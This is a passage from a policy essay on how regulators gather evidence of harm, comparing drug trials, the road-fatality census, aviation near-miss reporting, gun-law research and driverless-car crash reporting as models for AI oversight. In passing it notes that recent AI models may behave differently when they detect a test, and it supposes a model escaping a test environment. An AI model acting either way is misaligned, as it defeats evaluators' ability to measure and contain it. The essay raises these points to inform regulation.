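RECOVERY's design suits changing products fairly well, because researchers could add and drop treatments during the trial while using one shared comparison group. Suppose a state wanted to test four kinds of reminder that a chatbot isn't human, and each group needed 28,000 minors, as in the earlier example of hourly reminders. Four separate trials would need eight groups, or 224,000 minors, while one trial with a shared comparison group would need five, or 140,000. The company's updates would disrupt such a trial less, since they would reach all five groups at the same time. A result could still go out of date if a later model responded differently to the reminders.

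The number of uses is a bigger obstacle. The older drugs that the experts reviewed had about five approved uses each, listed on the label, so each use could be judged separately. People use one general chatbot for homework, medical questions and companionship, and no label limits its uses. If a law required evidence only for the uses a company claims, the company could stop claiming that its chatbot provides good companionship and change nothing else. Lawmakers would have to require data on how people actually use the product. An average across all users could also mislead. RECOVERY's overall figure, for example, combined a large benefit for patients on ventilators with a possible harm to the least ill.

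Many AI harms also have no agreed test. The RECOVERY trial measured deaths, and toxicologists have standard studies for cancer and birth defects. Researchers have no equivalent for emotional dependence on a chatbot, and they disagree about which measure of fairness a hiring tool should meet. If a law applied "no data, no market" to these harms, companies could submit whichever measures made them look best. Unlike chemicals, recent AI models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

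A legislature can require companies to supply evidence even before a detailed standard exists. Congress didn't define "adequate and well-controlled" in 1962, and the FDA took until 1970 to write detailed rules. But medical researchers had been running randomized trials since the 1940s, so the FDA could draw on a method that experts broadly accepted. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably grading a chatbot's replies to people at risk, which reviewers can already do with a common set of instructions. Lawmakers could require this grading first, and pay researchers to develop a measure of dependence before requiring companies to report it.

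## Roads, aviation and firearms: who keeps the common count

The FDA and the EPA needed evidence about particular products, and the companies selling them could supply it. To judge a speed limit or a gun law, researchers need a record of deaths across many places, which no company and no single state has much reason to keep. The United States has such records for roads, aviation and firearms. Researchers also need a denominator, such as miles driven, to turn deaths into a rate, and here the fields differ:

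| Field | Record of harm | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Federal census of fatal crashes | Miles driven, estimated from traffic counts |
| Aviation | Federal investigations of accidents | Flights and hours flown |
| Firearms | Death certificates | No regular count of gun owners |
| Driverless cars | Crash reports that a federal agency requires | Miles that one company volunteers |

### A federal count of state rules

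In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. States could no longer set conflicting standards, but they kept control of speed limits, drunk-driving laws and driver's licenses.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the act, began a census of fatal crashes in 1975. The census covers every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days. Federal money pays analysts in each state to turn police reports, death certificates and other records into one standard file, with details such as who was wearing a seat belt. Another federal agency estimates miles driven from the states' traffic counts.

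About 51,000 people died on American roads in 1966 and about 41,000 in 2023, a fall of a fifth. But Americans drove three and a half times as far in 2023, so deaths per 100 million miles fell from 5.5 to 1.26, or by 77%. The 1966 act didn't cause all of this decline, since the rate had already been falling for decades and roads and emergency medicine also improved.

In 1995 Congress repealed the national speed limit and let states choose their own, which made it possible to test the effect of raising the limit. Farmer, Retting and Lund (1999), in *Changes in Motor Vehicle Occupant Fatalities After Repeal of the National Maximum Speed Limit*, used eight years of the census to compare 24 states that raised the limit on interstate highways with seven that didn't. They estimated that the higher limits increased deaths of vehicle occupants on those highways by 15%, or by 17% per mile driven. Deaths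 on other roads didn't change, so something else is less likely to have made driving in the 24 states more dangerous.

Seven states make a small comparison group, and the states that kept the old limit may have differed in other ways. As with breach-notification laws, researchers could make the comparison because the states had different rules and a federal agency kept a common count.

The census has lasted for half a century, under presidents who disagreed about regulation. One likely reason is that carmakers, insurers and state highway departments all use it, and none of them expects it to threaten their existence.

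### Whether drivers use up the safety gains

The economist Sam Peltzman, the critic of the 1962 drug amendments, also doubted that the car standards saved lives. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he argued that drivers who feel safer drive faster or less carefully. He used figures from 1947 to 1965 to predict how many people would have died in later years without the standards, and found that the actual number of deaths was about the same. Fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were being killed.

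Drivers would have to change their behavior a lot for this to happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people in cars and 20 pedestrians die each year, and that a new standard cuts an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 40%. If drivers become careless enough to have 20% more crashes, 72 occupants and 24 pedestrians die, so total deaths still fall from 120 to 96. The whole gain disappears only if crashes rise by 50%.

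Peltzman's prediction also rested on 19 annual figures, from which he tried to separate the effects of about half a dozen factors, such as income, alcohol and the number of young drivers. With so little data, a modest change to the model could change the prediction.

State seat belt laws, which began in the mid-1980s, allowed a better test. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) used the differences in when states adopted them and found that belts reduced deaths overall, though by considerably less than NHTSA had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers killed more pedestrians or cyclists.

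Drivers may offset part of the benefit of some rules. Researchers could check this for seat belts because the census includes everyone who dies in a crash, inside a car or not. A count of only people in cars would have missed any harm that drivers shifted to pedestrians.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents in the United States, including those of small private planes. Since 1975 it has been independent of the Department of Transportation, whose Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules for flying. The board publishes what it thinks caused an accident and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or change a rule. It often criticizes the FAA.

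Airlines can't refuse to take part, because the board can demand records and testimony. The law also bars plaintiffs from using the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages, although they can use much of the factual material its investigators gather. That removes some of the fear of lawsuits that Wagner described among manufacturers.

Investigations start only after something has gone badly wrong. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

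The FAA responded with a program for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove identifying details before they share a report. The FAA also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports the event within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

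So pilots have a selfish reason to report, as well as the hope of helping others avoid the same mistake. The program now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. An AI engineer who saw a model escape from a test environment might report it under similar terms, but only a government could promise to waive a legal penalty.

These reports are useful for finding hazards but don't reliably measure how common they are. The waiver makes this worse, because a pilot has more reason to report a mistake that somebody else noticed. In an invented example, pilots make 1,000 altitude errors a year. Controllers notice 200, and pilots report 80% of those but only 10% of the rest, which makes 240 reports. If better radar lets controllers notice 600, reports rise to 520, even though pilots are making no more errors.

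From 2001, NASA telephoned a random sample of pilots to estimate how often hazards really occurred. It interviewed more than 20,000 of them about the hazards they had met and how much they had flown. When the Associated Press asked for the results in 2007, NASA refused, saying they could damage public confidence in the airlines and the airlines' business. After protests in Congress, it released some of the data, heavily edited to protect the pilots' identities, but it didn't continue the survey.

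Automatic records can avoid the problem of who chooses to report, but only if somebody studies them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators from the safety board then made a count that the FAA could have made before the crash. In records of 944,179 airline operations at the airport over about three years, they found 15,214 occasions on which a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

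### Many gun laws, few firm answers

American states have very different gun laws and have changed them many times since the 1970s. If separate laws were enough to produce knowledge, researchers should know a lot about which ones save lives.

RAND's research review *The Science of Gun Policy* has tracked what researchers know about the effects of gun laws through five editions. The first, in 2018, found that researchers had rigorously studied surprisingly few of more than 100 combinations of policies and outcomes. By the fifth edition, which covers 18 kinds of law, the number of studies had risen from 67 to 207 (RAND, 2026).

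The highest rating is "supportive evidence". Rosanna Smart, an economist who co-directed the project, told the magazine Governing that it requires a relatively large number of studies with consistent and precise findings. One kind of law had this rating for at least one effect in 2018. There were two in 2020, three in 2023 and four in 2026. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, lists the latest four:

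| Kind of law | Effect with supportive evidence |
|---|---|
| Requirements to store guns away from children | Fewer gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among young people |
| Higher minimum age for buying a gun | Fewer gun suicides among young people |
| "Stand your ground" laws, which widen the right to use deadly force | More homicides |
| "Shall issue" laws, which require officials to grant concealed-carry permits to anyone who qualifies | More homicides and violent crime |

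The evidence on the other 14 is weaker, though RAND rates some of it moderate, including the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides. A law may have a lower rating because few people have studied it properly, not because it fails.

Some of the biggest gaps concern the benefits of guns. In the first edition, essentially no research was available on four outcomes, three of which particularly mattered to gun owners or the gun industry. The final edition still reports major gaps on hunting and on how often people use guns to defend themselves. So the missing research doesn't favor just one side of the gun debate.

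### Money, data and the difficulty of inference

Politics explains part of this record. In 1996 Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, which barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Common Dreams' *What Does Research NRA Doesn't Want Funded Show?* (2018) reports that Congress also cut the agency's budget by $2.6 million, the amount it had been spending on firearm injury research.

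Gun-rights groups often point out that the amendment didn't forbid research, and other public and private funders paid for some. But CDC officials couldn't be sure which findings Congress would treat as advocacy, and they largely avoided the subject for more than two decades. Jay Dickey later regretted the result and called for more research.

Congress resumed funding gun violence research in its 2020 budget, with $25 million a year for the CDC and the National Institutes of Health. The University of Michigan's *Catch Up on the Latest Research Illuminating the Effects of Gun Violence* (2025) cites a count of more than $137 million in federal spending on this research since 2020.

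The recovery didn't last. The Trace's *What Cutting Gun Violence Prevention Research Really Means* describes layoffs that sharply reduced the CDC staff who worked on gun violence. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *RAND ends 2 gun violence research initiatives* (2026), federal support has nearly disappeared under the Trump administration. RAND is closing its review and a second program that gave more than $33 million to 74 projects. Andrew Morral, who led both, said that cuts to federal research had increased competition for private money and that few donors wanted the trouble this subject brings.

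More money would help, but it wouldn't supply data that nobody recorded. Death certificates cover gun deaths in every state, and the count continued after 1996, but the United States has no comparable record of gun ownership. RAND therefore had to estimate the share of households with a gun in each state, and its published estimates stop at 2016. This gap is serious because RAND found that household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states, more than any other factor it examined.

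Researchers lacked good data even on the firearm laws themselves. *Development of the RAND State Firearm Law Database and Supporting Materials* (Hoch, Nabel and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason many studies compared states in a single year instead of following them over time. A single-year comparison can't separate the effect of a law from whatever made the state pass it. RAND's database now records state firearm laws since 1979. State AI laws are recent enough that someone could record them from the start.

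Some of the difficulty would remain even with generous funding and complete records. Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, point out that researchers have only 50 states to compare and that outcomes such as mass shootings are rare. States also tend to pass several gun laws within a few years, so it is hard to tell which one had an effect. Because the laws are rarely identical, researchers must also decide which are similar enough to treat as one.

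Weak data can exaggerate effects as well as hide them. Suppose a law reduces homicides by 3%, and a typical study has a standard error of four percentage points. An estimate then has to reach about 8% to be statistically significant, so any study that finds a significant reduction will report one more than two and a half times the true size. A legislature that read only the significant results would expect far too much from the law.

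Some researchers add the laws up into a score instead of separating them. One study that Murphy and Morral cite found that states with about 27 more gun laws had a 24% lower rate of mass shootings. A legislator can't tell from this which of the 27 to pass. The score may also partly reflect other traits of states that are willing to regulate guns.

*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates the effects of six kinds of law on gun deaths from the fifth year after the laws began. Its clearest result is for laws on children's access to guns, with a best estimate of 6% fewer gun deaths and a 95% range from no change to 11% fewer. For waiting periods, the best estimate is 5% fewer, with a range from 12% fewer to 4% more. In a state with 1,000 gun deaths a year, that range would be from 120 fewer deaths to 40 more each year.

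Guns and cars each killed more than 40,000 Americans in 2023, but researchers know less about guns, partly because gun deaths have been recorded in less detail. The road census describes each crash in detail, so a researcher can compare a driver who wore a belt with an unbelted passenger in the same car. A death certificate contains little information about the gun, its owner or how the shooter got it. A more detailed federal record of violent deaths started with a handful of states in the early 2000s and didn't include all 50 until 2018.

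The number of well-supported kinds of law grew from one to four, which suggests that funding mattered, although researchers also gained years of data and better methods. The wide ranges suggest that many questions would still be open even if Congress had never cut the funding.

### Crash reports without miles

Harm from driverless cars is probably better documented in public than harm from any other AI product. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The order covers both driverless cars and cars with driver assistance, where a person must still pay attention.

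The order's current form took effect in June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash if anyone dies or goes to a hospital, if the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag inflates. For driverless cars, the same deadline applies if any vehicle has to be towed away. Companies include less serious crashes of driverless cars, such as those where the damage probably exceeds $1,000, in a monthly report.

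Earlier versions covered crashes with any property damage, so a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. Dropping such cases saves effort, but the number of reports can then fall without any improvement in safety. Researchers who compare 2024 with 2026 first have to remove the minor crashes from the earlier figures.

The order requires little work from companies. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, a request to extend the order for three years, estimates the work at 19,208 hours a year for all companies together, or roughly ten full-time employees. The previous version took an estimated 31,319 hours.

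Reports on driver-assistance systems are much less complete. Most of these cars belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may never hear about a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes for that reason alone. The 2025 version stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes in which the car only needed a tow. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticized this change.

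The larger problem is that companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they operate or how far the cars drive. California requires companies testing there to report mileage, but the federal order does not. The agency designed the order to find defects that might need a recall, and one alarming crash can be enough for that, though not for comparing two companies.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, ran into this problem when it studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo, Google's sister company, voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. The institute found ten crashes involving cars from another company, Zoox, that a person would probably have reported to the police. Human drivers in the same study had about four such crashes per million miles, by a rough calculation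 from the institute's figures. Zoox's crash rate would therefore match the human rate if its cars had driven 2.5 million miles and be a tenth of that if they had driven 25 million, but the public record doesn't show how far they drove.

### What Waymo's 82% assumes

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The rates are 0.67 and 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. The figures come from several sources:

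| | Crashes | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | Waymo, in reports that NHTSA requires | Waymo, voluntarily |
| Human drivers | Police reports that states collect | Government estimates of traffic |

People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the human crash rate to match. That share is a national estimate and may be wrong for the cities where Waymo operates. But without any adjustment the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

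Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive, since crowded parts of a city have more crashes. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage figures are annual averages. The 82% may not hold on freeways, which the human benchmark leaves out, or in snow, since none of the cities gets much.

The comparison is with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. That is a sensible way to estimate the effect of replacing average driving with Waymo's cars. The advantage over a sober taxi driver in a new car would probably be smaller, but Waymo says no public data exist for taxis or human ride-hailing.

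The institute's study partly confirms the result. Using about 50 million driverless miles, it found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Its researchers had to judge which crashes were of that second kind, and they included only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes they examined from all companies. In San Francisco they found only 35% fewer such crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but a city considering robotaxis should look at both.

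The institute used Waymo's own mileage figures, which it couldn't check independently. Even if Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, its cars would still have about 80% fewer injury crashes. The advantage would disappear only if the true mileage were less than a fifth of the published figure.

A bigger concern is that a company can decide whether to publish its miles after seeing its crash record. If only companies with good records publish, the public will see low crash rates and may wrongly assume they apply to every driverless car. Waymo could also stop publishing if its record got worse.

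The 82% figure also doesn't measure the effect of any regulation, because it compares driverless cars with human drivers. It would still be a useful baseline for judging a new rule, as long as mileage data remained available. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless cars spread widely.

NHTSA could fix much of this by requiring every company to report its driverless miles by city each month. It already has broad legal power to demand reports and answers to specific questions. Waymo already publishes most of these figures, so the requirement would mainly affect the companies whose crash rates nobody can calculate.
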